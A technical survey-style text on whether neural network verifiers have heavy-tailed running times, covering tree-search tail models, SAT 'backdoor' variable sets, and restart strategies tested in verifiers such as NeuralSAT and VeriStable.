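No published study appears to have fitted a tail to the running times of repeated runs of a neural network verifier on one query. Kaulen and colleagues note that running times vary drastically between queries and between verifiers, and that this variation is not well understood. Calling the running times "heavy-tailed" is therefore an analogy with other kinds of combinatorial search. A few experiments have repeated runs, but not enough times to test the analogy.

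The closest experiment is in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), which introduces a verifier called Oliva. A deterministic version always explores the subproblem that seems most likely to contain a counterexample, while a randomized version sometimes picks a less promising one at random. The experiment ran the randomized version five times on each of 690 queries, with a 1,000-second time limit. The randomized version's times were mostly between half and twice those of the deterministic version, and the paper concludes that randomness has no substantial effect.

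That is some evidence against an extreme spread on typical queries, but it is weak evidence about tails. If one run in ten on some query were extremely long, five runs would include no such run 59% of the time. Oliva also randomizes only the order in which it visits subproblems, and chooses the neuron to split by a fixed rule. A proof requires closing every subproblem, whatever the order, so the seed can hardly change the amount of work. The seed can make a large difference only to how long it takes to find a counterexample.

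The two versions did sometimes differ by more than a factor of two. The paper gives full results for only one random run. In that run, the randomized version solved 11 queries that the deterministic version missed, and missed 40 that the deterministic version solved, so the two disagreed on 51 of the 550 queries that at least one of them solved. The seed and the different search rules may both contribute to this disagreement, and one run is not enough to separate their effects.

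*SoundnessBench* (2024), which presents a set of queries for catching verifiers that give wrong proofs, includes a smaller test. It ran α,β-CROWN with five seeds on two small image classifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds. Every verdict stayed the same on one network, but on the other the verifier refuted between 55.6% and 66.7% of the known-false properties, depending on the seed, which would fit five or six queries out of nine. The variation came from the random starting point of the attack, so it arose before branch and bound began. The paper reports verdicts for this test but no running times. Only α,β-CROWN accepted a seed among the four verifiers in the study, which may help explain why such tests are rare.

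Runs can also differ without a change of seed. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that checks whether a classifier's label stays the same under any change to a small number of pixels. The paper compares it with a rival verifier on 70 queries, without parallel processing and with a limit of 1,800 seconds. In a repeat with the same settings, the paper's verifier solved 18 queries, up from 15, and the rival solved 12, down from 18, which reversed the ranking.

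Deng and colleagues attribute this to timing noise. Both programs time some sample computations before choosing how to split the problem, and when several plans look almost equally fast, tiny differences in the measured times determine which one is chosen. After Deng and colleagues smoothed the estimates in their own verifier, it chose the same plan each time. Measuring the spread across seeds therefore also requires running one seed several times, to see how much of the spread remains when the seed is fixed.

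## Why tree search produces heavy tails

Much like neural network verifiers, the logic and scheduling solvers that showed heavy tails split a problem into cases and search the resulting tree. A simple mathematical model explains why a few of their runs take so long, and parts of it also apply to splitting neurons.

### Experiments with Latin squares

Half of the tail indices that Gomes and colleagues estimated come from a puzzle called quasigroup completion. The solver gets an N × N table with some cells filled, and must fill the rest so that each of N symbols appears exactly once in every row and column. It picks a cell, tries a symbol and continues until the table is full, backtracking whenever it reaches a contradiction.

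On one 11 × 11 table with 30% of the cells filled, the median number of backtracks soon settled at 1 as more runs were added, but the average kept fluctuating. After 100,000 backtracks, 0.5% of the runs were still unfinished.

| Problem | Tail index |
|---|---|
| 11 × 11 table, 30% filled | 0.47 |
| 15 × 15 table, 30% filled | 0.32 |
| 15 × 15 table, 40% filled | 0.15 |
| 30 × 30 table, 55% filled | 0.39 |
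| Register allocation (a compiler problem) | 0.10 |

For the 30 × 30 table, the solver used a stronger check to rule out symbols, testing whether all the empty cells in a row or column could still take different symbols. With this check, small tables needed almost no search and their heavy tails disappeared, but the tails returned on larger tables. Tighter bounds in a neural network verifier might similarly settle the easier queries without a search but leave a heavy tail for the others.

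Two results suggest that the search tree causes the heavy tail. Tree search had a heavy tail on a logistics problem, but a solver that repeatedly adjusts a complete trial solution did not. Tree search also had no heavy tail on unsolvable problems. A gamma distribution best fitted the running times for one unsolvable table, and a normal distribution fitted those for another.

Unusually short runs can be as striking as unusually long ones. When the solver scheduled a 16-team tournament, the median run took over two million backtracks, but about 1% of runs took fewer than 10,000.

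Gomes and colleagues explain both the short and the long runs by supposing that a few critical variables largely determine all the others. If the solver sets these correctly early on, little search remains. If it makes a bad choice near the top of the tree, it may try exponentially many settings of the other variables, none of which can work, before it undoes that choice.

### Loosely and tightly constrained problems

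Whether a solvable problem's running times have a heavy tail depends on how constrained the problem is. In *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005) generated random problems with 17 variables, each with eight possible values, and varied the share of value pairs that the constraints forbid. They ran a randomized solver at least 10,000 times on each problem and let every run finish, so no running times were censored.

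When the constraints forbade 5% to 7% of pairs, the survival curve followed a power law over several orders of magnitude. The heavy tail disappeared at around 9%. At 19% and 24%, the tail was exponential, and nearly all runs were long. Random problems of this kind switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 25%.

The longest runs on some loosely constrained problems were longer than any run on the tightly constrained ones. After a bad choice in a tightly constrained problem, the solver soon reaches a contradiction and backtracks. In a loosely constrained problem, it can go much deeper before reaching one, so it has a larger subtree to search.

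More efficient solvers had heavy tails over a wider range of problems, extending closer to the switch at 25%. This may be why the 15 × 15 table in the earlier experiments still had a very heavy tail when 40% filled, even though tables of that size become mostly unsolvable at about 42%. Cohen and Beck's *Fat- and Heavy-Tailed Behavior in Satisficing Planning* reports a similar pattern in planning, where heavy tails tend to appear on relatively relaxed problems that take little effort on average.

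In neural network verification, the perturbation radius plays a comparable role. A large radius usually allows many counterexamples, a smaller one allows few, and below some radius there are none. If the analogy holds, the heaviest tails should occur at radii where counterexamples are still plentiful, but the attack settles most of those queries before branch and bound begins. Benchmarks like Oval21, whose designers looked for radii at which both the attack and a simple bound fail, probably contain many queries close to the radius where counterexamples disappear. Repeated runs on one of those queries might all take a long time without their runtimes having a heavy tail.

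### The unbalanced-tree model

*Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search* (Chen, Gomes and Selman, 2001) uses abstract models of tree search to show how heavy tails can arise. In its unbalanced-tree model, the probability of i mistakes near the top of the tree is (1 − p)pⁱ, where p is the chance of another mistake. Each mistake multiplies the runtime by b, the number of branches at each split, so a run with i mistakes takes T = bⁱ steps.

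To find the tail, add up the probabilities of making i or more mistakes:

P(T ≥ bⁱ) = (1 − p)(pⁱ + pⁱ⁺¹ + pⁱ⁺² + …) = pⁱ.

Now write t for bⁱ, so that i = log_b(t). Then

P(T ≥ t) = p^(log_b(t)) = t^(log_b(p)) = t^(−α), with α = −log_b(p).

This is a power law, although the survival curve is strictly a staircase that meets it at each power of b. The tail is heavy because the chance of i mistakes shrinks exponentially with i, while the resulting runtime grows exponentially with i.

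The mean running time is the sum of each cost times its probability:

E(T) = (1 − p)(1 + pb + (pb)² + …).

The sum is finite only if pb is less than 1, in which case it equals (1 − p)/(1 − pb). The mean of T² has the same form with b² in place of b, so the variance is infinite when pb² is at least 1.

Take b = 2 and p = 1/2. Half of the runs make no mistake and take one step, a quarter take two steps, an eighth take four, and so on. Each possible number of mistakes adds 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 to the mean, and since there is no limit on the number of mistakes, the mean is infinite. The tail index is exactly 1. Other values of p give very different tails:

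| Chance of another mistake, p | Tail index (b = 2) | Mean steps | Variance | Runs of 1,024 steps or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 1.3 | finite | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.3 | 1.74 | 1.75 | infinite | 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.71 | 0.5 | infinite | infinite | 1 in 32 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | infinite | infinite | 1 in 3 |

A real tree has a limited depth. Suppose that no run can make more than 30 mistakes, so the longest takes 2³⁰ steps, or about a billion. With p = 1/2, each number of mistakes from 0 to 29 adds 1/2 step to the mean, and the runs that reach the limit add 1, so the mean is 16 steps. The standard deviation is about 40,000 steps. With p = 0.9, the median run takes 64 steps, while the mean is about 51 million. If the time limit is far below a billion steps, the benchmark's results will look the same as with an unlimited tree.

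The search tree has to be unbalanced to produce a heavy tail. Suppose the solver searches a balanced binary tree from left to right, and the only solution is equally likely to be at any of its 2ⁿ leaves. The search is then equally likely to take any number of steps from 1 to 2ⁿ. Most runs are long, but none takes more than twice the average, so there is no heavy tail.

Gomes, Fernández and colleagues derived essentially the same formula and checked it against real searches. They recorded the depth of each solution-free subtree their solver entered and how much work it took to search. In one problem, each extra level of depth made such a subtree about 0.54 times as likely but 4.0 times as much work to search. The formula gives a tail index of 0.44 for these factors, and the estimate from the running times was 0.443. In another problem, the factors were 0.66 and 4.8, and the tail index was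 0.26 from the formula and 0.27 from the running times.

This is good support for the model, because neither factor came from fitting the tail. In the tightly constrained problems, the depths were no longer exponentially distributed and the heavy tail was absent, as the model predicts. However, the formula gives only a lower bound on the tail, because it counts the work in a single subtree and a run may enter several.

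### Backdoors

The chance of a mistake is an input to the model. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) proposes a reason why some runs make so few mistakes. A backdoor is a set of variables such that, once the solver gives them the right values, a fixed method called the sub-solver can finish the problem in polynomial time.

Backdoors can be very small. Williams and colleagues found a backdoor of 12 variables in a logistics planning problem with 6,783 variables, and one of 53 in a circuit design problem with 8,704. They modified a solver to record how few variables it had set before its simplification rules found a solution, so smaller backdoors may exist.

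Twelve variables with two values each have only 4,096 combinations, which a solver can check quickly if it is given the right variables. But there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, so the solver cannot try every set and instead uses a scoring rule to pick promising variables. Gomes and Walsh describe a lucky run as one that picks the backdoor variables early and sets them correctly.

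A proof needs a strong backdoor, a set of variables for which the sub-solver can finish the problem whatever values they take. Some problems also have small strong backdoors. Mausam's *Advanced Satisfiability* gives the example of an unsolvable planning problem with 392 variables and a strong backdoor of three. A solver that branches on those three first has at most eight cases to check.

### From variables to neurons

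Splitting a ReLU neuron resembles setting a two-valued variable. Fixing one neuron can also determine the states of others, as in the small network worked by hand, where x₃ had to be active whenever x₄ was. Gomes and Walsh list linear programming among the possible sub-solvers, and fixing every unstable neuron leaves a linear programming problem, so the set of all unstable neurons is always a strong backdoor. It would be more useful to know how much smaller the smallest strong backdoor is, but there seem to be no published measurements for neural networks.

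In any finished proof that used linear programming for its bounds, the number of different neurons the verifier split on would give an upper limit. The fast bounds in α,β-CROWN do not quite fit the definition, which requires that if the sub-solver can settle a problem, it can still settle it after another variable is fixed. Davis and colleagues point out that these bounds can become looser when the limits on a neuron's input become tighter.

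The order of the splits matters even for a proof. In the hand-worked network, the proof took two subproblems when the verifier split on x₄ first. With the same simple bounds, it takes three if the verifier splits on x₃ first. If x₃ is inactive, x₄ must be too, and the output is −1. If x₃ is active, the bound on the output is still 1, so the verifier has to split on x₄ as well.

This effect can be much greater in a larger network. Suppose a verifier can prove a property by splitting on five neurons, which creates at most 32 subproblems. If it first splits on ten neurons that make no difference, it must repeat that work in each of 1,024 branches, for a total of up to 32,768 subproblems. A useless split at the bottom of the tree would add only one.

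So the unbalanced-tree model could apply to proofs if the number of useless early splits varied randomly from run to run. The unsolvable Latin squares are evidence against this, since the solver chose its variables partly at random and still had no heavy tail. However, only a few of these problems were tested, and they may not have had small strong backdoors. The repeated runs of the verifier Oliva are not evidence either way, because Oliva always chose its neurons by a fixed rule.

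### Where the analogy is weaker

The bounds in a neural network verifier improve gradually, whereas a contradiction in a logic problem is either there or not. Suppose a bound starts at −1 and must reach 0, and each split raises it by 0.1 in both halves. The verifier then needs ten levels of splits, or about a thousand subproblems. If each split raises the bound by only 0.05, it needs twenty levels, or about a million subproblems. This difference arises without the verifier making a mistake or depending on luck in either case.

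Differences like this could make runtimes heavy-tailed across queries even if no single query has a heavy-tailed runtime, as in the mixtures described earlier. If the share of queries that need at least d levels is pᵈ, and each level doubles the work, then the work across queries follows a power law with index −log₂(p), by the same calculation as for the unbalanced tree.

Most verifiers also choose their splits deterministically. α,β-CROWN normally uses a rule called FSB, which shortlists neurons by a quick-to-compute score, then tries a split on each and computes the resulting bounds. It makes the same choice on every run as long as the computed values are the same, so a bad choice makes every run on the query slow.

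A GPU can process about 15 levels of the tree at once, so the first 15 mistakes add little to the running time. Under the model with p = 1/2, only one run in 32,768 makes 15 or more mistakes. The tail index stays the same, because a run with one more mistake is still half as likely and takes twice as long, but far fewer runs reach the tail.

A verifier that processes subproblems in batches can also work on several subtrees at once. A traditional backtracking solver can spend hours in a subtree that contains no solution before it tries a neighboring one where a solution is easy to find. A batch can include subproblems from both, which should make very slow counterexample searches rarer. Batching helps less with proofs, because the verifier must close both subtrees anyway.

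### Logic problems written as neural networks

The networks in the 2025 competition's SAT ReLU benchmark encode logic problems, which connects the two fields directly. Each problem is a random 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable.

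A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLU neurons, and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if every clause is true, and the second rises above 0 if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so it satisfies the formula. A proof that no counterexample exists shows that the formula is unsatisfiable.

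One such network uses the neuron ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) for the clause above. If every input is 0 or 1, this neuron equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons. Each variable also has two neurons, ReLU(xᵢ − ½) and ReLU(½ − xᵢ), whose sum is ½ only if xᵢ is 0 or 1. The second output adds up how far each of these sums falls short of ½.

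In this network, a verifier that replaces each ReLU separately with straight lines has to branch on every unsatisfiable formula. Setting every input to ½ makes all the clause neurons 0, because any three terms then add up to more than 1. The second output should reject this input, but the straight lines allow each of a variable's two neurons to equal ¼, which adds up to the required ½.

Which neuron the verifier splits on matters a great deal. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses gives 700 hidden neurons, all unstable. Splitting on ReLU(xᵢ − ½) forces xᵢ to be 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, so the 100 neurons of this form are a strong backdoor for linear programming. Splitting on a clause neuron is nearly useless because the branch where the neuron is inactive adds only the constraint that the clause is true, which any counterexample must satisfy anyway.

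According to Mausam, random 3-SAT formulas are hardest at about 4.3 clauses per variable, where they also switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. The benchmark includes formulas on both sides of this point. If verifiers behave like the solvers in the earlier experiments, a heavy tail is most likely to appear among its satisfiable formulas with fewer clauses.

The competition results can't be used to determine whether such a tail exists, because the competition records one run per query and the benchmark is meant to catch wrong verdicts. A direct test would make a verifier choose which neurons to split partly at random, then run it thousands of times on some of the satisfiable formulas. A heavy tail in those runtimes would show that splitting neurons can produce one. It would be weaker evidence about image classifiers, which have many layers and trained weights. Random 3-SAT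 formulas also tend to lack the small backdoors found in practical problems.

### What bad early splits cost

Lookahead branching provides some evidence about real verification queries. To score a neuron, the verifier tries splitting it, tries a second split in each half, and uses the results. The usual rule considers only the immediate effect of the first split. Lookahead takes extra time, so Davis and colleagues used it only for the first five levels or rounds of branching, then returned to the usual rule. If mistakes near the top of the tree add much more time than later ones, lookahead should help most on slow queries.

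Marabou took 538 seconds on one query about a network that looks up records in a database when it used its usual rule, and 66 seconds with lookahead, including 7 seconds for the lookahead itself. The difference is a factor of about eight, the same slowdown that three mistakes cause in the unbalanced-tree model with b = 2. On an easy query, lookahead increased the time from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

The table shows how many queries Marabou solved within half an hour per query, using two rules for choosing which neuron to split. BaBSR estimates how much a split would tighten the bound, while pseudo-impact tracks how much past splits have helped Marabou's search. NAP contains properties about patterns of active neurons, NN4Sys contains networks used in computer systems, and the MNIST row combines four networks that classify handwritten digits.

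| Benchmark | Queries | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

The gains are large on NAP but small on MNIST. Besides better splits, they may come from information that Marabou's lookahead keeps when it finds that a neuron must be active or inactive. When Davis and colleagues stopped Marabou from keeping this information, Marabou with BaBSR still solved 47 queries on NAP and 80 on NN4Sys, but its average time on the solved NN4Sys queries rose from 115 to 148 seconds.

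The NAP result was also sensitive to small changes in the depth setting. Marabou solved 36 queries at depth 4, 47 at 5, 36 at 6 and 45 at 10. If deeper lookahead steadily improved the splits, the count should not drop between 5 and 6. Slightly different early splits may determine whether about a dozen queries finish within half an hour, as expected if a few early choices matter a lot. Repeated runs at each setting would show how much of the difference is timing noise.

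α,β-CROWN gained less. On proofs that needed branching, lookahead made it between 15% and 24% faster on average, depending on the benchmark. Over all six benchmarks, with limits of 200 to 450 seconds, it solved 619 of 1,072 queries instead of 617. Its usual rule, FSB, already looks one split ahead, so it may have avoided the worst choices to begin with. At least on these benchmarks, looking one split further rescued only two of the 455 unsolved queries. The rest may need much better splits than lookahead can find, or tighter bounds, or simply a very large tree in any order.

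## Restarting a search that takes too long

Lookahead is meant to prevent bad early splits. A verifier can also undo them by restarting, which means abandoning the search and beginning again with a different order of splits. Restarting discards the work already done, so it is worthwhile only if a new search is likely to finish sooner than the old one would have.

### The expected time with a fixed cutoff

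Suppose a verifier restarts whenever a run reaches a cutoff of c seconds, and each run is independent of the earlier ones. Let T be the time a run would take if nothing stopped it. Each attempt lasts min(T, c) seconds and finishes with probability P(T ≤ c). If it doesn't finish, the verifier is back where it began. The expected total time R(c) therefore satisfies

R(c) = E[min(T, c)] + P(T > c) · R(c),

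which rearranges to

R(c) = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

For the power law P(T > t) = t^(−1/2), an attempt stopped after at most c seconds lasts 2√c − 1 seconds on average and finishes the search with probability 1 − 1/√c. The expected total time is the first quantity divided by the second, and it is smallest when √c = 1 + 1/√2, a cutoff of about 2.9 seconds. The verifier then needs 2.4 attempts and about 5.8 seconds in total on average, while the mean time without restarts is infinite.

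| Cutoff | Chance that an attempt finishes | Expected total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 5% | 24 s |
| 2 s | 29% | 6.2 s |
| 2.9 s | 41% | 5.8 s |
| 10 s | 68% | 7.8 s |
| 100 s | 90% | 21 s |
| 600 s | 96% | 50 s |
| None | 100% | infinite |

Using a cutoff three times as long as the best one adds two seconds here, but no run would ever finish if the cutoff were a third of the best length. Restarts also remove the heavy tail, because the chance that every attempt so far has failed shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. Restarting at the best cutoff lowers the chance that the search is still running after 100 seconds from 10% to about one in 80 million.

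In the real school timetabling problem from the earlier experiments, about 80% of runs finished within a thousand backtracks, so a search restarted at that point would take at most 1,000/0.8, or 1,250, backtracks on average. Without restarts, the average is at least 50,000, since 5% of the runs took more than a million.

R(c) depends only on the survival curve up to the cutoff, so estimating it doesn't require knowing whether the tail is a power law or a log-normal, which a 600-second limit is too short to determine. With a cutoff of 10 seconds, the expected time is 7.8 seconds under the power law and about 6 seconds under the log-normal that resembled it. Finding out whether restarts would help on a query therefore takes much less computation than identifying its tail.

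One can estimate R(c) from repeated runs, including those that timed out. In the earlier example, three of the ten runs on one query finished within 20 seconds, at 2, 5 and 20 seconds. With a cutoff of 20 seconds, the attempts would have averaged 16.7 seconds and 30% would have finished, so the estimate is 56 seconds. A cutoff of 2 seconds lowers the estimate to 20 seconds, but based on a single lucky run. It is safer to choose the cutoff on one set of runs and check it on another.

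Start-up overhead changes the best cutoff. Relaunching α,β-CROWN for each attempt on the power-law query would add six seconds per attempt, raising the best cutoff to about 8 seconds of search and the expected total time to about 16 seconds. Restarting the search inside a running program avoids most of this overhead.

### When restarts do not help

If running times are exponential, with P(T > t) = e^(−λt), then E[min(T, c)] = (1 − e^(−λc))/λ and P(T ≤ c) = 1 − e^(−λc). Their ratio, the expected total time with restarts at cutoff c, is 1/λ for every c, which is also the mean without restarts. Restarting therefore doesn't reduce the expected time, and any overhead increases it.

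Restarts do harm when a long run is close to finishing. In the balanced tree described earlier, the running time is spread evenly between zero and some maximum M. Restarting after time c raises the mean from M/2 to M − c/2, so a short cutoff nearly doubles it.

If the shortest possible run takes longer than the fixed cutoff c, P(T ≤ c) is zero and the verifier never finishes. Every proof has a minimum runtime because the verifier must close all the subproblems in some tree. A fixed cutoff can therefore make a complete verifier incomplete. *Restarts*, a documentation page for the general constraint solver Choco-solver, warns that tree search with restarts is no longer complete unless the number of restarts is limited. It also recommends restarts only with a branching rule that changes from run to run. α,β-CROWN's usual rule is deterministic, so a restart would build the same tree again.

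The formula does not apply to the pooled curve of a benchmark, because a restart begins the same query again instead of drawing a new one. With a cutoff of 1 second in the earlier mixture of 1-second and million-second queries, the pooled curve gives an expected time of 2 seconds per query, but the verifier would never solve the slow half. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* chooses one schedule for a whole set of problems, but avoids this error by using a separate distribution for each problem.

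### Restarting without knowing the distribution

For a new query, nobody knows the run-time distribution, since measuring it would mean solving the query many times. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, proposed a sequence of cutoffs that works reasonably well for any distribution:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The user chooses the unit for the cutoffs, such as a second or a thousand subproblems. Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds a cutoff twice as large as the largest one.

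This spreads the time evenly over short and long runs. By the end of the first run of length 4, there have been four runs of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, so each length has had 4 units of time. By the end of the first run of length 2ᵏ, each of the k + 1 lengths has had 2ᵏ units. Whichever of these lengths suits the query best has therefore had 1/(k + 1) of the total time, and k grows only with the logarithm of that time.

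Luby and colleagues proved that restarting at the best fixed cutoff gives the lowest possible expected time if the runtime distribution is known. If this strategy takes ℓ units of time on average, their sequence of cutoffs takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ on average when ℓ is large. They also proved that no strategy chosen without knowing the distribution can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for every distribution.

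The table compares expected times for four kinds of query, with a unit of one second. The doubling strategy uses cutoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on.

| Time of a single run | No restarts | Best cutoff | Doubling | Luby sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1/2 | infinite | 5.8 s | 7.9 s | 10.6 s |
| Exponential, mean 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Always 100 s | 100 s | 100 s | 227 s | 996 s |
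| 1 s for one run in ten, otherwise endless | infinite | 10 s | infinite | 17 s |

Doubling is faster than the Luby sequence on the power-law query and on the one that always takes 100 seconds. On the last query, its expected time is infinite, because each attempt is 90% as likely to be needed as the one before and lasts twice as long. The Luby sequence keeps returning to short runs, and one of them soon succeeds.

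The guarantee does not account for time limits. A query that always takes 100 seconds would time out under the Luby sequence with a 600-second limit, although a single run would solve it easily. A larger unit reduces the time lost to short runs. SAT solvers, which look for values that satisfy a logical formula, can use very small units. *Revisiting Restarts of CDCL* (Zhang, Chen and Cai, 2024) reports that these solvers may restart hundreds of times a second. A neural network verifier needs much longer runs because it has to compute bounds for every subproblem.

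### What a restarted search can keep

So far each attempt has begun with nothing from the previous one. A verifier that learns clauses can carry some of its work forward. If the splits ℓ₁, …, ℓₖ lead to a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample, the verifier records the clause

¬ℓ₁ ∨ ¬ℓ₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬ℓₖ,

meaning that at least one of those neurons must be in the other state in any counterexample.

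The small network worked by hand is the simplest example. According to Duong and colleagues, once NeuralSAT has closed the case where x₄ is inactive, it learns the clause "x₄ is active" and returns to the top of the tree. The clause now fixes x₄ without a split, and NeuralSAT rules out a counterexample in the active case too. Since this step involved no guess, NeuralSAT has proved the property.

Clauses can also combine to give new ones. Suppose NeuralSAT has four rules about neurons 1 to 5:

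- If 1 is active, so is 2.
- If 1 is active and 5 is inactive, 3 is active.
- If 2 is active, so is 4.
- 3 and 4 are never both active.

The search makes neuron 5 inactive, splits on some other neurons, and then makes neuron 1 active. The rules then force neurons 3 and 4 to both be active, which is a contradiction. Tracing the contradiction back shows that the splits in between did not contribute to it, so NeuralSAT learns "1 is inactive or 5 is active". It can then jump back over those splits and immediately set neuron 1 to inactive.

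A clause about k neurons rules out one in 2ᵏ combinations of neuron states. On a network with 62,464 neurons, the clauses averaged 16 neurons each. Duong and colleagues point out that a 16-neuron clause excludes 2^62,448 combinations, but that is only one in 65,536 of the total. The clause forces a neuron's state only when the new search has already fixed the other 15 in the states that led to the contradiction. Shorter clauses are therefore much more useful after a restart. *PICID* (2025) describes how to shorten clauses by working back through the proof of each contradiction and leaving out the splits that the proof did not use.

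A learned clause follows from the query itself, so it stays true whatever order the next search uses. It can also hold for other queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses when the network is the same and the new query allows only some of the inputs and outputs that the old one did. For example, anything impossible within a radius of 2/255 of a picture is also impossible within 1/255 of it, though the reverse need not hold. Reusing clauses on a benchmark would make the time for one query depend on which queries came before it, so the log should record their order.

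### NeuralSAT's restarts

In Duong and colleagues' experiments, NeuralSAT restarts once it has explored 300 branches or run for 50 seconds. It discards its splits and everything it deduced from them but keeps the learned clauses, then begins again at the top of the tree with a different order of neurons. After three restarts, the fourth search runs until it finds an answer or reaches the time limit, so restarting does not make NeuralSAT incomplete.

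Even without learned clauses, three restarts would give most of the benefit of restarting on a heavy-tailed query. Under the t^(−1/2) power law, 2.4% of runs without restarts are unfinished after 1,800 seconds, compared with about 0.007% of runs restarted at 50, 100 and 150 seconds. The mean runtime with no time limit would still be infinite because the fourth search has no cutoff, but this would rarely be visible in a benchmark with a time limit.

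Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT with and without restarts on 60 queries about CIFAR-10 classifiers, chosen to be hard for other verifiers. The time limit was 1,800 seconds, and they used the median of three runs. Restarts raised the number of solved queries from 38 to 58 but slowed the ten fastest queries somewhat, because a search that was about to finish had to begin again.

The median number of search steps fell by 11% and the median number of splits by 9%. These reductions look small beside a 53% gain, but the figures without restarts may understate how much searching was needed for queries that timed out, because a run stops adding to its count when it times out.

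All 60 properties were true, so the whole gain was in proofs. That is surprising if restarts work mainly by cutting off a heavy tail, because the logic solvers in the earlier experiments had heavy tails only on problems with a solution. The learned clauses may explain the gain, or the new order of neurons may have been better. This experiment cannot separate the two effects, because NeuralSAT both kept the clauses and changed the order every time it restarted.

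### VeriStable

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, extended NeuralSAT into VeriStable. It processes many subproblems in parallel and adds stabilization, which uses mixed integer programming to tighten the limits on selected neurons. If the tighter limits show that a neuron can have only one state after the splits so far, VeriStable doesn't have to split on it.

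VeriStable restarts when it has processed a set number of subproblems, or when too many are still open. The second trigger suits a parallel search, where a growing list of open subproblems is a sign that the splits are not helping. The test used 51 hard queries about handwritten digits, again all with true properties, and a 900-second limit. The last column is calculated from the published averages, which count each timeout as 900 seconds.

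| Version | Solved | Average time, all queries | Average time, solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s | 484 s |
| Stabilization only | 6 | 833 s | 333 s |
| Parallel | 14 | 713 s | 220 s |
| Parallel, restarts | 17 | 741 s | 423 s |
| Parallel, stabilization | 38 | 431 s | 270 s |
| Parallel, stabilization, restarts | 48 | 330 s | 295 s |

With parallel search alone, restarts solved three more queries but raised the average time, so the other queries must have become slower. Duong, Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the abandoned searches on the three newly solved queries, but each of those had previously counted as 900 seconds, so solving them could only lower the average. Even if the three slowest solved queries took the full 900 seconds each, the other 14 averaged at least 320 seconds, compared with 220 for the 14 solved without restarts.

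With stabilization as well, restarts raised the count from 38 to 48. On the cactus plot, the version with restarts is slower for its 23 fastest queries and faster for the other 25. This pattern would be expected if restarts come too early for easy queries. A longer first cutoff might avoid much of the slowdown, but the paper does not compare cutoffs.

The gain of ten queries is more convincing than the gain of three. The VeriStable test seems to have used one run per query, and in the FocusBranch experiments, timing noise alone changed one verifier's count by three and the other's by six out of 70.

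### Do restarts need learned clauses?

Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would be unlikely to help verifiers that do not learn clauses, because a restart would just rerun the program with another random seed. They did not test this. By the formula for R(c), restarting with a new seed and carrying nothing forward can help a great deal or not at all, depending on the query's run-time distribution.

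Li, Fleming and colleagues construct an extreme theoretical case in *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers*. Their satisfiable formulas have log₂ n key variables that must all be true. A solver that assigns values at random gets them all right with probability 1/n. If it gets one wrong, it enters a part of the search tree that has no solution and takes exponential time to search. A solver that sets the key variables first, and restarts as soon as one is false, needs about n very short attempts. For n = 1,024, that means ten key variables and about a thousand attempts. The solver keeps no information between attempts, but it must choose the right variables and restart at the right moment.

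For proofs, however, the same paper shows that restarts add no power to a solver without clause learning if it can always choose the best variable to split on. Its final attempt has to build a complete proof by itself, so the earlier attempts are wasted. Restarts can still help a solver without clause learning if it chooses badly. The earlier example proof took 32 subproblems with a good order and 32,768 after ten useless splits. If one order in ten were good, a single run would take about 29,500 subproblems on average. Restarting with a new order after every 32 subproblems would reduce the average to 320. It is unknown whether the orders in real verification queries differ this much.

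The closest measurements come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran a leading SAT solver 100 times on each of 272 problems, each time with a random initial variable order. They compared each run with the solver's normal run on the same problem.

| Compared with the normal run | Satisfiable problems | Unsatisfiable problems |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 times as fast | 4.7% of runs | 0% |
| At least twice as fast | 25.7% | 1.7% |
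| At least twice as slow | 25.2% | 7.8% |
| At least 4 times as slow | 15.0% | 5.2% |

A lucky order is fairly common when a solution exists and very rare when the solver has to prove that none does. These solvers already restart and learn clauses, so runtimes might vary more in a simpler search.

Zhang and colleagues then made three solvers periodically forget part of what they had learned, and tested each on two sets of 400 competition problems. The table gives the range of changes in the number of problems solved.

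| What the solver forgets | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|
| Order of variables | +1 to +8 | −2 to +5 |
| Preferred values | 0 to +7 | −2 to +3 |
| Learned clauses | 0 to +7 | −12 to −6 |

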